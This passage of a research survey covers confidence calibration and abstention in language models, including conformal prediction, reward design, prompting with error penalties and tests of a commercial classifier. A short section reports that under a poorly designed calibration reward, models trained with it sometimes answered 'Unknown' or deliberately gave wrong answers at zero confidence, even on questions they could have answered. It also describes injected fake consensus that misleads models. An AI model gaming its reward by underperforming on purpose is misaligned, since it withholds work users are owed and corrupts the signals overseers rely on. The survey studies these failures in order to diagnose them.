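A score can also be robust simply because it hardly ever changes. On SciQ, Platt scaling raised the robustness of sequence probability from 0.94 to 0.99 but lowered its sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04. Sensitivity is how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. If a model gives "Canberra" a score of 0.81 and "Sydney" 0.78, and rephrasing either answer changes nothing, the sensitivity for that question is 0.03.

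Stated confidence had a sensitivity of 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. P(IK), which is computed from the question alone, had a sensitivity of zero on both. P(True) had the highest sensitivity on either dataset, 0.25 on PopQA. Such scores depend mostly on the question, so they may stay high when a model gives a wrong answer to a question that looks familiar.

### Other models' answers in the prompt

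The question can stay the same while the surrounding text changes. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set a threshold using answers that models gave alone, then showed the same models a made-up conversation in which other models agreed on a wrong answer.

The experiments used conformal prediction, which here returns a set of options instead of one answer. The set contains every option whose probability is above a threshold, and the threshold is chosen so that the set includes the correct option for 90% of questions. Papers call both this percentage and the answer rate "coverage", but the two are unrelated.

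Suppose the threshold is 0.40. A model answering alone gives Canberra a probability of 0.60 and Sydney 0.30, so the set contains only Canberra. After reading six messages in favour of Sydney, it gives Canberra 0.20 and Sydney 0.70, so the set contains only Sydney.

Hu and Su tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The share of sets that contained the correct option fell from 90% to 74% when the other models all gave the same wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when the other models disagreed with each other or all gave the correct answer. When each model had its own threshold, the share fell to 61% for Qwen2.5 but stayed at 90% for Gemma 2.

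Hu and Su considered a system that answers only if the set contains a single option and otherwise passes the question to a person. They averaged the four models' probabilities and looked at the questions on which the messages had changed the top answer from right to wrong. In 12% of these cases, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have given it without asking anyone. For a single, larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figure was 71%. That model was also the most confident of those tested when it answered alone.

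The six identical votes for a wrong answer are an extreme case, and the experiment used only multiple-choice questions. But many systems add text to the prompt, such as search results or another model's draft, that was not there when the developer collected labels. The labelled sample needs to include such text because the score depends on everything in the prompt.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

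One reply to these results is that developers should train models to predict when they are right, instead of correcting scores afterwards. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on each multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers kept whole topics from each dataset out of training and used them for testing.

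The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this improvement may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the researchers asked the models to state it as a number before training and read it from a probe afterwards.

They then asked what the trained confidence was measuring. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option, and consistency as

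consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally probable. Suppose a model gives a wrong option 0.90 and splits the rest equally among the other three. Its accuracy is 0.03, but its consistency is 0.69. A confidence score that follows consistency will be far too high on this question.

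On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, trained confidence followed accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, its confidence followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The model often gave high confidence to questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

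Yax and colleagues also tested every trained model on all the datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

Training therefore produces a signal that carries over to new subjects, but this signal is largely the same as agreement among repeated answers and also misses errors that the model repeats. Yax and colleagues did not test abstention directly and used only small models that answered without reasoning. It is an open question whether larger models that reason first have the same limitation.

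*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested abstention with a trained score. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 8,000 of its own TriviaQA answers to judge whether each was correct, then recalibrated its judgements using other TriviaQA questions. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned copy had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.648 for P(True), so its better ranking of answers partly carried over.

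The thresholds kept errors within the expected limits on TriviaQA but not on Natural Questions. At a threshold of 0.65, the selector's selective error was 16.2% on TriviaQA and 45.7% on Natural Questions. At 0.85, where calibrated scores would allow at most 15% errors, the rates were 11.3% and 33.8%. The study also awarded points for correct answers and deducted points for errors, according to the threshold. On Natural Questions, the selector scored slightly below a system that always abstains, though the difference was no longer clear after the researchers corrected the grading mistakes they had found.

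Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the stated confidence together, but the reward needs care. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, compared rewards on three models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. If the reward depends only on correctness, the stated number c has no effect on it, and models trained this way were the most overconfident. A better reward subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score:

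reward = 1 − k(1 − c)² for a correct answer, and −kc² for a wrong one

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when it states c = p, where it equals p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1, this is p², which always rises with p. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.12 for an honest attempt, but gets 0 if it deliberately answers wrong and states zero confidence.

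The experiments support this. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts, with some of the texts removed. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with the correctness reward, 20.3% with k = 1 and 9.6% with k = 2. Some models trained with such flawed rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, even to questions they could have got right.

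With k = 1, models kept nearly all their accuracy in most of the tests, and their stated confidence was well calibrated on one set of maths problems. However, the main results are for test questions from the datasets the models were trained on. They show that a suitable reward can remove overconfidence on questions like those in training, but they don't show whether the improvement lasts on different questions.

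### Reweighting for a known shift

If a developer knows how the mix of questions has changed, the existing labels can still be useful. Take the earlier example in which a model gives a score of 0.8 to 50 answers about state capitals, with an accuracy of 95%, and to 50 citations, with an accuracy of 65%. Now suppose users ask for citations 80% of the time. The developer can give each labelled answer of type x the weight

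w(x) = share of x among new questions / share of x in the labelled sample

The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for capitals and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for citations. Weighting lowers the accuracy from the original 80% to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%, which is correct for the new mix.

Weighting also assumes that accuracy within each type of question stays the same and only the mix changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Weighting fails in this section's first example if the model is worse at the new subject and the labelled sample contains no questions about it, because there are no relevant labels to weight. Uneven weights also make the estimate noisier. Here the 100 weighted labels give about as much precision as (Σw)²/Σw² = 100²/136, or 74, unweighted ones.

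In practice the weights are usually unknown, and estimating them well enough to give a guarantee can take a very large sample. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that must answer at least a minimum share of questions while keeping selective error below a limit. In one simulated case, their method issued its first certificates at a sample size of 4,096 when the weights were known and 524,288 when it had to estimate them. They also proved that if a developer knows only how large the weights can get, no valid method can reliably certify every achievable target, whatever the sample size.

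Reweighting has no effect in Hu and Su's experiment because the questions are the same before and after the messages are added, so every weight is 1. The developer could count the messages as part of the question, but would then need to know how often each kind will appear, and someone who writes the messages on purpose can change them at any time.

When Hu and Su collected labels in the new setting and set the threshold on answers given after the misleading messages, 90% of the sets again contained the correct option. But the system abstained more often. It answered 3.6% of the questions with these messages by itself, down from 9.2% with the old threshold. This remedy also requires the developer to anticipate the new setting and collect labels for it.

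### Monitoring with labels

A developer who doesn't know what will change can keep marking answers after launch and adjust the threshold. Kotte tested adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold t after every question:

new t = t + γ × (e − α)

Here e is 1 if the system answered and was wrong, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001. Kotte gives the rule with the opposite sign, which would make the system answer more often after an error. This is probably a slip in the text, because the adaptive thresholds helped in some of the tests.

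Adaptive thresholds helped when the change was gradual. When Kotte split datasets by the order of their documents to imitate drift over time, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and adaptive ones in 1 of 25. In the 16 transfers to new datasets, adaptive thresholds missed the 10% limit in 14 cases at each of the seven values of γ, as often as fixed ones did.

Even when this rule works, it controls only the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, so the selective error (the share of its answers that are wrong) can still be high if it answers few questions.

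A stricter monitor stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. It works like the betting test described earlier and abstains unless the evidence so far indicates that the limit is being met. On easier data it still answered 65% to 97% of inputs. But it requires a label for every question, including those on which the system abstained, showing whether the model's answer would have been correct. Kotte proved that this requirement is unavoidable if the shift can take any form. With labels only for answered questions, any method that sometimes answers will exceed the limit under some shift.

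Labels also tend to arrive late, and neither method solves this problem. Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers a day, labels take a week to arrive, and selective error jumps from 10% to 30%. By the time the first label for the new questions arrives, the service has given 7,000 answers, about 2,100 of them wrong instead of 700. Monitoring with delayed labels therefore also depends on conditions changing slowly compared with the delay.

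Once the labels arrive, a large change is easy to spot. If the true error rate were at a certified limit of 13%, 20 answers would contain six or more errors only about 4% of the time. A developer who runs this check every day needs a test that accounts for repeated checks, for the same reason that trying many thresholds requires a correction.

### Refusing to certify

The last option is to issue no certificate when the evidence is too weak. Liu and colleagues tried this with labelled questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD and new questions about news articles from NewsQA. The system had to answer at least 60% of the new questions with a selective error of at most 10%. They ran the procedure 1,000 times with each of two models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 runs.

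A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact reported success in 99.9% of the runs with Llama. Its selective error in those runs averaged 27.8%, nearly three times the limit. With DeepSeek, it reported success only once, and that report was also wrong.

The refusals seem to have been right. Liu and colleagues later used the labels for the new questions to estimate that Llama could answer only 5% of them within the 10% limit, and DeepSeek 21%. More data would not have made the 60% target achievable, so the operator would have needed a better model or a lower target.

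However, a method that always refuses would have done equally well on this test. Across 1,024 simulated settings, this method issued certificates in 583 when given the weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them, and none of these certificates was wrong.

Refusal also protects only against the kind of shift the method allows for. The version that estimates weights assumes that the developer has sorted questions into groups in advance and that every question in a group has the same weight. Liu and colleagues simulated cases that break the second assumption by making the harder questions within a group more common. The method could not detect the change from its data, and it certified thresholds whose true error rate was above the limit.

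## Experiments on whether models abstain when their confidence is low

Even a confidence threshold that suits the questions prevents errors only if the model or a separate program applies it. A developer can have the model answer every question and use a separate program to withhold answers whose confidence scores fall below the threshold. Most of the abstaining systems described so far work this way. Alternatively, the developer can state the penalty for an error in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer.

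Suppose a model states 80% confidence in the answer "Canberra" and a wrong answer loses nine points. Under the scoring rule, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 90%, so a program applying the rule would withhold the answer. A model given the same rule in its prompt may answer anyway, because nothing in the system compares its stated confidence with the 90% threshold.

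Raising a confidence threshold applied outside the model can never increase the answer rate, but a model that decides for itself whether to answer may answer more often under a stricter rule. A developer can still certify the model's own decisions with the exact binomial bound. But if the error rate is too high, the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only try another prompt.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

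*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes putting a confidence threshold in test instructions because of how benchmarks award points. If a correct answer earns one point while errors and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracts one point, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

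Penalizing errors is an old idea, but benchmarks have usually not stated the penalty in the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that if the penalty is hidden, developers would never agree on the right one, and no single model could do best under every penalty. If the penalty is stated, one model can guess when guessing raises its expected score and abstain when it does not, as students do in exams that deduct points. The paper also recommends stating the penalty in mainstream benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate test for false statements. It defines behavioral calibration as answering exactly when the model's probability of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

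The 2026 version calls this an open rubric and tests it by rewarding abstentions instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and an error scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct scores p on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above t. A penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors gives the same rule.

Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four commercial models, with and without the rule. They also tried a simple confidence check, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the average score when an error costs one point:

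| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and adding the check helped further. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

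Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Their proposal mainly concerns what benchmarks should reward, and the experiment does not test whether training on such benchmarks would make models abstain more sensibly in ordinary use.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of penalties in a test called RiskEval, described in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models that a correct answer earned one point, an abstention zero and an error −λ, with λ between 0.1 and 100. The models also had to state their confidence. The questions came from GSM8K; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard set written by experts.

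Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 9% at a penalty of λ = 0.1, or above 99% at λ = 100. A model that applied these thresholds would answer far fewer HLE questions at the higher penalty, but abstention rates barely changed. Stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is correct.

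The prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer. However, abstention stayed almost the same when Wang and colleagues added an instruction to abstain if confidence was too low.

They then applied an external threshold of λ/(1 + λ) to the models' stated confidence. The table shows results for five of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ so that the largest penalties do not dominate. Always abstaining scores zero.

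| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The outside threshold improved the scores of all ten models. This is evidence for using stated confidence, since it was low for many answers that the models gave anyway. But the gain says little about whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that answers everything with accuracy a has a score of

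(a − λ(1 − a)) / (1 + λ) = a − λ/(1 + λ)

With an accuracy of 10% and a penalty of 10, this is 0.10 − 0.91 = −0.81. Withholding 90% of the answers at random would raise it to −0.08. When most answers are wrong and errors are heavily penalized, abstaining for almost any reason helps. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero probably because its stated confidence was rarely high enough for it to answer.

All ten models still scored below zero with the outside threshold, which is evidence against relying on stated confidence. If the stated confidence had been calibrated, every accepted answer would have had an expected value of at least zero, so answers with very high stated confidence must have been right much less often than stated. Recalibration might have removed the negative scores, but perhaps only by making the program abstain on nearly everything.

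The outside threshold worked better on easier questions, though the gains were small. On GPQA Diamond at the same high penalties, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.063 to 0.007. On GSM8K, however, it slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score averaged over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425. The model was underconfident, so the program withheld correct answers. The HLE results come from only 128 questions at each penalty.

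### The option to abstain and the size of the threshold

A stated penalty might have no effect on a model simply because the prompt does not make clear that abstaining is allowed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with 12 versions of four open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from three stages of post-training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, in which an abstention counts as partly correct, and half of them added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

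The table shows abstention rates on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Qwen3 14B was not among the 12 versions.

| Model | Extra line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions | no | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12 versions | yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | no | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | yes | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
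| Qwen3 14B | no | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording also had large effects. A prompt that set no threshold but allowed the model to say "I don't know" led to 55% abstention, while two paraphrases of the same 75% rule led to 35% and 10%.

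Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, so the flat rate with the line is not conclusive by itself. A model that gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right would also abstain on nearly everything at all three thresholds. But abstention also did not rise without the line, when it had plenty of room to. In four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points as the threshold increased.

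Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model that follows the rule, and whose estimate of being right stays fixed, cannot abstain on a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. Without the extra line, an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal across five thresholds, and in one version 40.1% did. The threshold in the prompt may change the estimate itself, which would make some reversals consistent with the rule.

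One explanation is that the models had no usable estimate to compare with the threshold, so Moon supplied one. The prompt showed the model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt described only an abstract quiz, without the question or the answer.

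Qwen3 14B did better, at 0.46, when the prompt supplied a probability, but its decisions about its own answers barely changed with the threshold. A model can therefore apply the rule to a number in the prompt without applying it to its own uncertainty. Larger models may follow such rules better, as Moon tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds.

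### Moon's outside threshold

Moon compared the models' own decisions with those of a program that applied a threshold to P(True). Isotonic regression recalibrated the scores using labels from the same two datasets, excluding the label of the answer being scored. The table shows this comparison for prompts that included the extra line. Each error subtracts t/(1 − t) points, and always abstaining scores zero.

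| Threshold | Answer rate: model / program | Accuracy among answers: model / program | Points per question: model / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.05 / 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.05 / 0.01 |

All figures are averages over the 12 versions, so the points cannot be calculated exactly from the other columns. As the threshold rose, the program's answer rate fell, while the models' barely changed. The program's advantage was clear at 0.5, where it was ahead for all 12 versions. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. At 0.9, grading about three replies per version differently would have eliminated the difference.

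The program's advantage at 0.5 came mainly from answering more questions. When Moon made it answer as many questions as the model, it was not clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. Both scored far below the ideal of about 0.47 points, which a system would have earned at every threshold by answering exactly the questions it would get right.

The program also depended on labels from similar questions. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored below zero, about 0.28 points per question less than the models' own decisions. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so a P(True) score that corresponded to 80% accuracy on TriviaQA probably corresponded to much lower accuracy there. When Moon fitted the recalibration on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but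 still beat the models' own decisions by about 0.21 points at a threshold of 0.5.

A threshold of 0.75 on OLMo 3's raw P(True) scores yielded −0.89 points per question. Recalibrating the scores raised this to −0.04 with 100 labelled TriviaQA answers, 0.02 with 200, and 0.04 with 2,540. A few hundred labels removed most of the loss, but even thousands produced only a small gain over always abstaining.

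### Stated confidence and the later decision

However, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a close connection between a model's stated confidence and its decisions by changing the order of the task. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

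Kumaran measured how well the confidence score predicted that choice, how well it predicted correctness, and the difference between the two:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

The average gap was +0.16 over 46 combinations of eight models, four datasets, two prompts and two confidence measures. In the models that did not reason before answering, the gap for token probabilities was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better than the other measure in those models. In the models that reasoned first, neither measure was consistently better at predicting correctness.

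Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions to answer or abstain better than it predicts correctness even if it measured only the chance of being right. If a model gave every answer it rated at 60% or more and withheld the rest, stated confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, however badly it predicted correctness. To test whether stated confidence measures anything else, Kumaran removed the part that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.49.

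Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to the model's readiness to commit to an answer, but the test does not fully establish this. Suppose a model forms one internal estimate of being right, made up of the evidence in its token probabilities plus random error, and uses it for both the stated number and the decision. Removing the evidence would leave the error, which would still predict the decision but not correctness. Under either explanation, part of what makes stated confidence high is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

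Kumaran also probed the hidden states of Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters. A probe applied just after the answer, before the option to abstain appeared, achieved an AUROC of 0.94 in predicting whether the model would later abstain. A similar probe achieved only 0.66 in predicting whether the answer was correct.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran computed a direction as the difference between the average hidden states for answers with high and low stated confidence. After removing the part that overlapped with a similar direction for token probabilities, Kumaran added the remainder to the model's hidden state during the decision. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. This steering experiment covered one model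 and 200 test questions.

Kumaran's result is compatible with RiskEval's because RiskEval varied the penalty, while Kumaran kept the instructions the same and compared answers with different confidence. A model can abstain more often when it is less confident without adjusting for the size of the penalty. Asking for the decision in a separate step may also help. Moon cites an earlier study in which models made better choices when the decision was presented on its own, or when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

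### Prompts that target errors better

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompting method meant to make models withhold wrong answers specifically. The prompt asks for an answer with a stated confidence, lists the payoffs, and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, an error −1 and an abstention 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p), which is at least 0.4 when p ≥ 0.7.

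After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess, to count how many withheld answers would have been wrong. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA. The last column gives each method's score under the payoffs above.

| Method | Answer rate | Selective error | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers kept | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | −0.05 |
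| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.45 |
| Outside threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.34 |

With I-CALM, the model withheld nearly two-thirds of its wrong answers and kept four-fifths of its correct ones, so the abstentions were far from random. But always abstaining would have scored 0.40 points per question, more than I-CALM did. Answering would have scored more on average than abstaining only if the selective error had been below 30%.

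An external threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini at the same answer rate, but I-CALM did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Zong and colleagues score abstention by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of correct answers kept, then subtracting 1, so random abstention scores zero. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than the best alternative at the same answer rate.

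The plain instruction to say "I don't know" earned the most points with GPT-5 mini, but it made Llama abstain on 99.8% of questions. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining influenced decisions most, which seems to conflict with Moon's finding that the size of this reward hardly mattered. Moon interprets their results to mean that whether a prompt rewards abstention at all matters more than the size of the reward.

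### Training models to abstain

Reinforcement learning can directly reward the decision to answer or abstain, using the same points as RiskEval. Moon reviews several attempts, including *Mitigating LLM hallucination via behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning* (2025), which put the threshold in the prompt during training. The trained model's decisions did not change with the threshold, but its score improved when a threshold was applied to its confidence from outside the model.

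*Honesty over accuracy* (2025) found that a single model trained with many error penalties responded only weakly to the penalty stated in the prompt. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. This second result is the best evidence in Moon's review that a model can learn to decide well when to abstain. But this approach requires a new training run for each penalty, and the operator has to know in advance how heavily to penalize errors.

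Training of this kind can also produce a model that always abstains. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a correct answer earns one point while an error loses nine. Answering every question then averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points per question, while always abstaining scores zero. Once every sampled reply is an abstention, all replies earn the same reward, so further training can't teach the model to answer the questions it could get right.

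Moon instead used supervised fine-tuning to train OLMo 3 on examples that gave an answer only when recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold in the prompt. With examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a looser threshold that was not in its training examples. With examples at four thresholds, the answer rate fell as it should, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. That model scored above zero at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but at 0.75 it scored no better than always abstaining.

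The same method worked better on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After the model was trained on examples at only two thresholds, its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question. Moon ran this training only once and tested the model on 500 questions.

OLMo 3's learned abstention was also easy to undo by accident. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the answer rate at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to at least 93%. Training at four thresholds did not prevent this.

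## Observations of commercial systems and their users

Observing a product in use can reveal problems that a benchmark misses, because the product receives questions that nobody chose for a test, and people or programs act on its answers. But hardly anyone marks those answers as right or wrong. Without marks, an operator can count how often a system abstains but cannot calculate its selective error. User complaints are a poor substitute, because people often don't know enough about what they are asking to recognize a wrong answer.

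### Error and abstention rates that developers publish

In September 2025, OpenAI published a post about *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The last column is calculated from the others:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

The newer model made far fewer errors because it abstained much more often, as in the later comparison by Kalai and colleagues. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

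When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also tested several models on prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled, and used another model to check the claims. With reasoning, 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of claims. The 4.8% figure is therefore only a rough estimate. It also comes without a confidence score for each response, so a user cannot tell which responses are likely to contain errors.

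Other developers' documents differ in how much they report about abstention. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) sorts answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and unsure, which is enough to calculate selective error. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) gives a single accuracy figure of 72.1% on a revised version of SimpleQA. The selective error could be from zero, if the model abstained on the rest, to 27.9%, if it never abstained.

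OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 does include calibration curves, for part of MMLU. The base model had an ECE of 0.007, and the post-trained model, which customers received, had an ECE of 0.074. None of these documents gives a limit α on selective error with a tolerance δ. A developer could hardly offer one to all its customers, because such a limit holds only for a particular distribution of questions, and each customer asks different questions.

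### Jev and the meaning of its confidence score

Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, provides a more direct test of abstention because it returns probabilities instead of text. A program sends it data and a question, and Jev chooses from a list of options, places the data on a scale, or gives the probability that a statement is true. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the product, the first two types of answer also come with a confidence score, which developers can use to decide whether to act on the answer.

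In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), promises "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with all answers. However, Almeida explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking, not calibration. Almeida also writes that Jev cannot hallucinate. Jev cannot invent an option not on the list, but it can choose the wrong one.

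The confidence score is not itself a probability of being correct. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula from the company's documentation. For K options, of which the most probable has probability p,

confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

The confidence score is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. A score of 0.5 means a probability of 75% with two options but about 51% with 77. A threshold of 0.9 requires a probability of 95% with two options and 90% with 77. A developer who uses one threshold for every question in a program therefore applies different standards depending on the number of options, and may not notice.

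### Independent tests of Jev

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets with about 346,000 requests, which cost less than ten dollars in total. On the 22 datasets where Jev chose from a list, its top probability had an ECE of 0.028 when all answers were pooled. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, and the unweighted average of the 22 datasets' ECEs was 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22.

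They also kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence. The table shows four datasets, with accuracies converted to error rates:

| Dataset | Task | ECE | Error rate if all answered | Selective error at 50% answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 | Topics of texts in 205 languages | 0.045 | 18.5% | 1.8% |
| Banking77 | Intents of bank customers' messages | 0.087 | 20.3% | 3.7% |
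| ANLI | Whether one text implies another | 0.102 | 26.1% | 13.1% |
| Emotion | Emotions in short messages | 0.279 | 41.5% | 26.7% |

Jev's confidence clearly helped separate right answers from wrong ones on all four. But a customer who knew only the pooled ECE could not have predicted whether the selective error would be 2% or 27%. Some apparent errors on Emotion may be mistakes in the labels, which come from hashtags. The results on older English benchmarks may also be inflated, because Jev did suspiciously well on MMLU's calculation questions and may have seen them in training.

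A smaller test shows how a customer might set a threshold. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026), a data engineer at the software company Verne, sent Jev part of Banking77. Jev's average confidence was 88.1%, but its accuracy was 79.5%. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 made up 41% of the total and were right 97.5% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. With a target of 95% accuracy, 58% to 60% of the messages could skip human review.

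The 41% is about 510 answers, of which about 13 were wrong. If Islam had fixed the threshold at 1.0 before seeing the labels, the exact binomial bound would certify a selective error of at most about 4% at δ = 0.05. This bound would hold only for messages drawn in the same way as these. The test used one public dataset and one run, with no messages from Verne's clients, so it does not show what error rate a bank would see.

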